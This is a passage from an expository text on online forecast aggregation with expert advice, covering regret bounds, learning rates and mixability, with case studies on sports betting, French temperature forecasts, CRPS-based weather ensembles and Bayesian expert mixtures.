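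Regret also does not measure how good the best expert is. The best football bookmaker had an average loss of 0.621 per match, whereas a forecast that gave each of the three results a probability of 1/3 would have had a loss of 0.667. In tennis, the best bookmaker's average loss was 0.390 per match, compared with 0.5 for a forecast that gave each player a probability of 1/2.

### Learning rates above the guaranteed limit

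An appendix to the study of 6,473 football matches compares several methods on the same data. The table shows each method's largest regret at any point in the prediction game.

| Method | Football | Tennis | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating, η = 1 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 2.08 and 1.39 |
| Averaging, η = 3/16 (football) or 1/4 (tennis) | 1.66 | 2.45 | 11.09 and 5.55 |
| Averaging, η = 1 | 1.13 | 1.11 | no constant limit |
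| Equal weights throughout (η = 0) | 2.54 | 3.79 | none |
| Best bookmaker so far (η → ∞) | 2.80 | 1.56 | none |
| Bayes mixture | 1.06 | 4.65 | none |
| Kalnishkan and Vyugin's algorithm, best setting | 1.89 | 1.51 | grows with n |
| Hedge (follows one expert at random), best setting | 2.37 | 1.42 | grows with n |

Averaging did better at a learning rate of η = 1 than at the rates covered by its guarantee, and slightly better than the aggregating forecaster. Vovk and Zhdanov found that the best learning rate for averaging in hindsight was close to 1 on both data sets, although its guarantee under the Brier loss holds only up to η = 1/4.

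The earlier approximation for forecasts that are close together suggests why. Suppose the bookmakers' probabilities for one tennis player have variance V, and their average differs from the outcome by e. At η = 1, the loss of the averaged forecast is about

2V(1 − 4e²)

below the mix loss. This is positive if the favourite wins and negative after an upset. If the true probability is p and the average forecast is close to it, the mean of e² is about p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Averaging then does at least as well as the mix loss over many matches, even though it does worse after upsets.

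An opponent could instead arrange an upset whenever the bookmakers disagreed. Such sequences can make the regret grow in proportion to n, and a forecaster that averages at η = 1 gives up protection against them. The bookmaker data contain no such opponent, so they cannot show how much that protection helps.

The last two rows of the table also overstate their methods' performance, because Vovk and Zhdanov chose the settings after seeing the results. A forecaster has to choose η in advance, but it can try high rates safely by treating several versions of itself as experts and combining them with the aggregating forecaster. With five versions, one of which is the aggregating forecaster at η = 1, the regret under the Brier loss is at most ln N + ln 5, so trying the other four adds about 1.6 to the bound.

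The Bayes mixture had the lowest regret in football and the highest in tennis. It sets its weights using logarithmic loss, so its guarantee does not cover the Brier loss. In the journal version, Vovk and Zhdanov report that the Bayes mixture, equal weighting and following the best bookmaker each failed badly on some natural subset of the data.

### Temperature forecasts in France

In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* (2025), Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues tested four methods of combining forecasts at 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. Météo-France, the national weather service, already uses one of these methods in its daily operations. The eleven experts were three numerical weather models, a statistically corrected version of each, and five quantiles from a corrected ensemble forecast. Each pair of station and lead time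 was a separate game of up to about 1,250 rounds under square loss.

The best single expert had a root mean squared error of 1.37 °C, and the weighted average forecaster had 1.27 °C. Subtracting the expert's mean squared error from the forecaster's gives a regret of about −0.26 squared degrees per forecast, or −330 over a full game. Regret was negative because averaging the models partly cancelled their errors. If temperatures spanned 40 degrees, the worst-case bound for averaging would be 3200 ln 11 ≈ 7,700 squared degrees, so the bound is a poor guide to performance on these data.

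The best fixed mixture of experts was a harder benchmark, with an error of 1.23 °C. Pfitzner and colleagues modified the four methods to compete with mixtures, which reduced the methods' errors to between 1.24 and 1.25 °C, still above that benchmark.

Pfitzner and colleagues argue that worst-case learning rates may be too cautious for weather, because the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. Their weighted average forecaster adjusts η to the observed spread of the experts' losses. Its regret bound is of order √n, although square loss on a bounded range allows a constant bound. The methods' ranking did not match their bounds. Before the modification, MLpol had an error of 1.38 °C, higher than the weighted average forecaster's, even though MLpol's bound adapts better to easy data.

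Low regret against a fixed expert also doesn't ensure a quick response to unusual conditions. For about ten days one December in Chamonix, every expert except the two lowest quantiles predicted temperatures that were too high. Those two had done badly for most of the game, so they had almost no weight in the combined forecasts. Discarding data more than 500 days old made the weights adapt faster, but not fast enough for this episode.

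In *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, V'yugin and Trunov (2021) developed a method for using knowledge of when each expert is reliable. They applied it to electricity demand, where a model may suit only one season or time of day. Each expert comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, which might fall gradually from 1 to 0 as its season ends. When updating the weights, the forecaster replaces the expert's loss with a weighted average of the expert's loss and the forecaster's own, where the weight on the expert's loss is the confidence. If each round's regret is weighted by the expert's confidence, the total regret against that expert is still at most (ln N)/η.

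### Forecasting a whole distribution

Many weather services forecast a range of possible temperatures, each with a probability. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures the loss of such a forecast. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. If outcomes lie between a and b,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ₐᵇ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Each threshold z defines a yes-or-no event, and the score adds up the square losses over all thresholds.

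V'yugin and Trunov (2019) showed in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* that the CRPS is mixable. The largest rate they prove is η = 2/(b − a), which gives a regret of at most ((b − a)/2) ln N. The forecaster applies a version of the two-outcome formula for square loss at every threshold. For plain averaging of the distributions, *Mixability of Integral Losses* (2019) gives a rate of 1/(2(b − a)), so the regret bound is four times as large.

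If a forecast puts all its probability on one value x, its CRPS is the absolute loss |x − y|. This loss is not mixable when the forecaster has to announce a single number, but it becomes mixable when the forecaster can announce a distribution. Suppose temperatures lie between 10 and 20 degrees, and two equally weighted experts are certain of 10 and 20. At η = 0.2, the mix loss is 2.83 whichever expert is right. Any single number loses at least 5 for one of the two outcomes, while a forecast that gives 10 and 20 degrees a probability of ½ each loses only 2.5 for either outcome.

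*AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the CRPS on temperature forecasts over India for 2024 and 2025. The experts were five ensemble systems, including NVIDIA's FCN3 and Google DeepMind's GenCast. In some runs, they also included a neural network trained to combine past forecasts. The main method competes with all fixed mixtures of the experts, as the universal portfolio does, and approximates the integral over these mixtures with 1,000 random ones. The table shows the average CRPS in degrees for forecasts up to three days ahead.

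| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Competing with all mixtures, network included | 0.503 |
| Competing with all mixtures | 0.515 |
| Weighted average of the five systems, η = 1 | 0.537 |
| Neural network alone | 0.541 |
| FCN3, the best single system | 0.583 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |

Dhanuka and colleagues prove that the regret against the best fixed mixture is at most ((b − a)(N − 1)/2) ln n plus a constant. For a range b − a of 40 degrees, N = 5 experts and n = 730 daily forecasts, the first term alone is 527 degrees. The forecaster's total loss over that period would be about 376 degrees, so the bound is uninformative for a test of this length.

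Dhanuka and colleagues show the measured regret only as curves, which rise slowly and look roughly logarithmic. They computed it against the best mixture on a small patch of north India, where the combined method had most outperformed the neural network. They call this the hardest region for the combined method, but choosing a region by that method's advantage over the network favours the method.

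The weighted average in the table uses a learning rate of η = 1, although the guarantee for a range of 40 degrees holds only up to η = 1/80. It did well across India as a whole, but around ten large cities its average CRPS was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for FCN3, a difference of 0.39. At η = 1/80, its total CRPS over two years of daily forecasts could exceed FCN3's by at most 80 ln 5 ≈ 129 degrees, or 0.18 per day, which is less than half the observed difference. The high learning rate may be responsible, but Dhanuka and colleagues do not explain the result or test other rates.

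### How the score determines the rate

The same experts can allow either constant regret or regret of order √n, depending on how the forecaster scores them. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, study experts that each maintain a probability distribution over the parameters of a model. The forecaster mixes these distributions with exponential weights and can score each expert in two ways:

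- The mean loss is the average loss over the expert's distribution.
- The annealed loss is −(1/η) ln of the average of exp(−η × loss) over the expert's distribution.

An expert's annealed loss is the mix loss over that expert's parameter values. When the forecaster mixes the experts' distributions, the mixture's average of exp(−η × loss) is the weighted mean of the experts' averages. The forecaster's annealed loss therefore equals the mix loss exactly, as under logarithmic loss, so its regret is at most (ln N)/η for any original loss function.

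The mean loss of the mixture is the weighted average of the experts' mean losses. This average exceeds the mix loss whenever the experts' mean losses differ, so the general guarantee is of order √(n ln N).

The faster rate applies only to regret in annealed loss, which may not be the loss the user cares about. Suppose outcomes are 0 or 1 and the original loss is absolute loss. Expert A always assigns probability ½ to each of the parameter values 0 and 1, so its mean loss is 0.5 and its annealed loss at η = 1 is 0.380. Expert B always puts all its probability on a value 0.4 away from the outcome, so both its losses are 0.4. Annealed scoring shifts nearly all the weight to A, and the forecaster's mean loss, summed over 10,000 rounds, is about 1,000 higher than B's.

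Jun and Ohn use quantile forecasts to set the width of prediction intervals that should contain the outcome a fixed share of the time, such as 90%. Their target, the expected quantile loss, has no curvature and so allows no constant bound. They therefore score the experts by mean loss and accept the slower rate. They tested the method on simulated series of 6,000 rounds with sudden changes in the noise. When large errors were common, its coverage stayed closer to 90% than that of an existing method.

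In a second application, the experts predict a probability density for each outcome and are judged by logarithmic loss. The annealed loss at η = 1 is then the logarithmic loss of the expert's forecast, so the faster rate applies to the intended loss. The experts differ in how smooth they assume an unknown function to be. With six levels of smoothness, the regret is at most ln 6 ≈ 1.79, however long the series. In simulations with three different functions, the forecaster's average loss stayed close to that of the best expert, and the weights moved to different levels of smoothness for different functions.

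Jun and Ohn show that the faster rate also holds for a single prediction if the loss is η-exp-concave in the parameters. A forecaster that predicts with the average parameter value then has a total loss at most (ln N)/η above the smallest total annealed loss of any expert.
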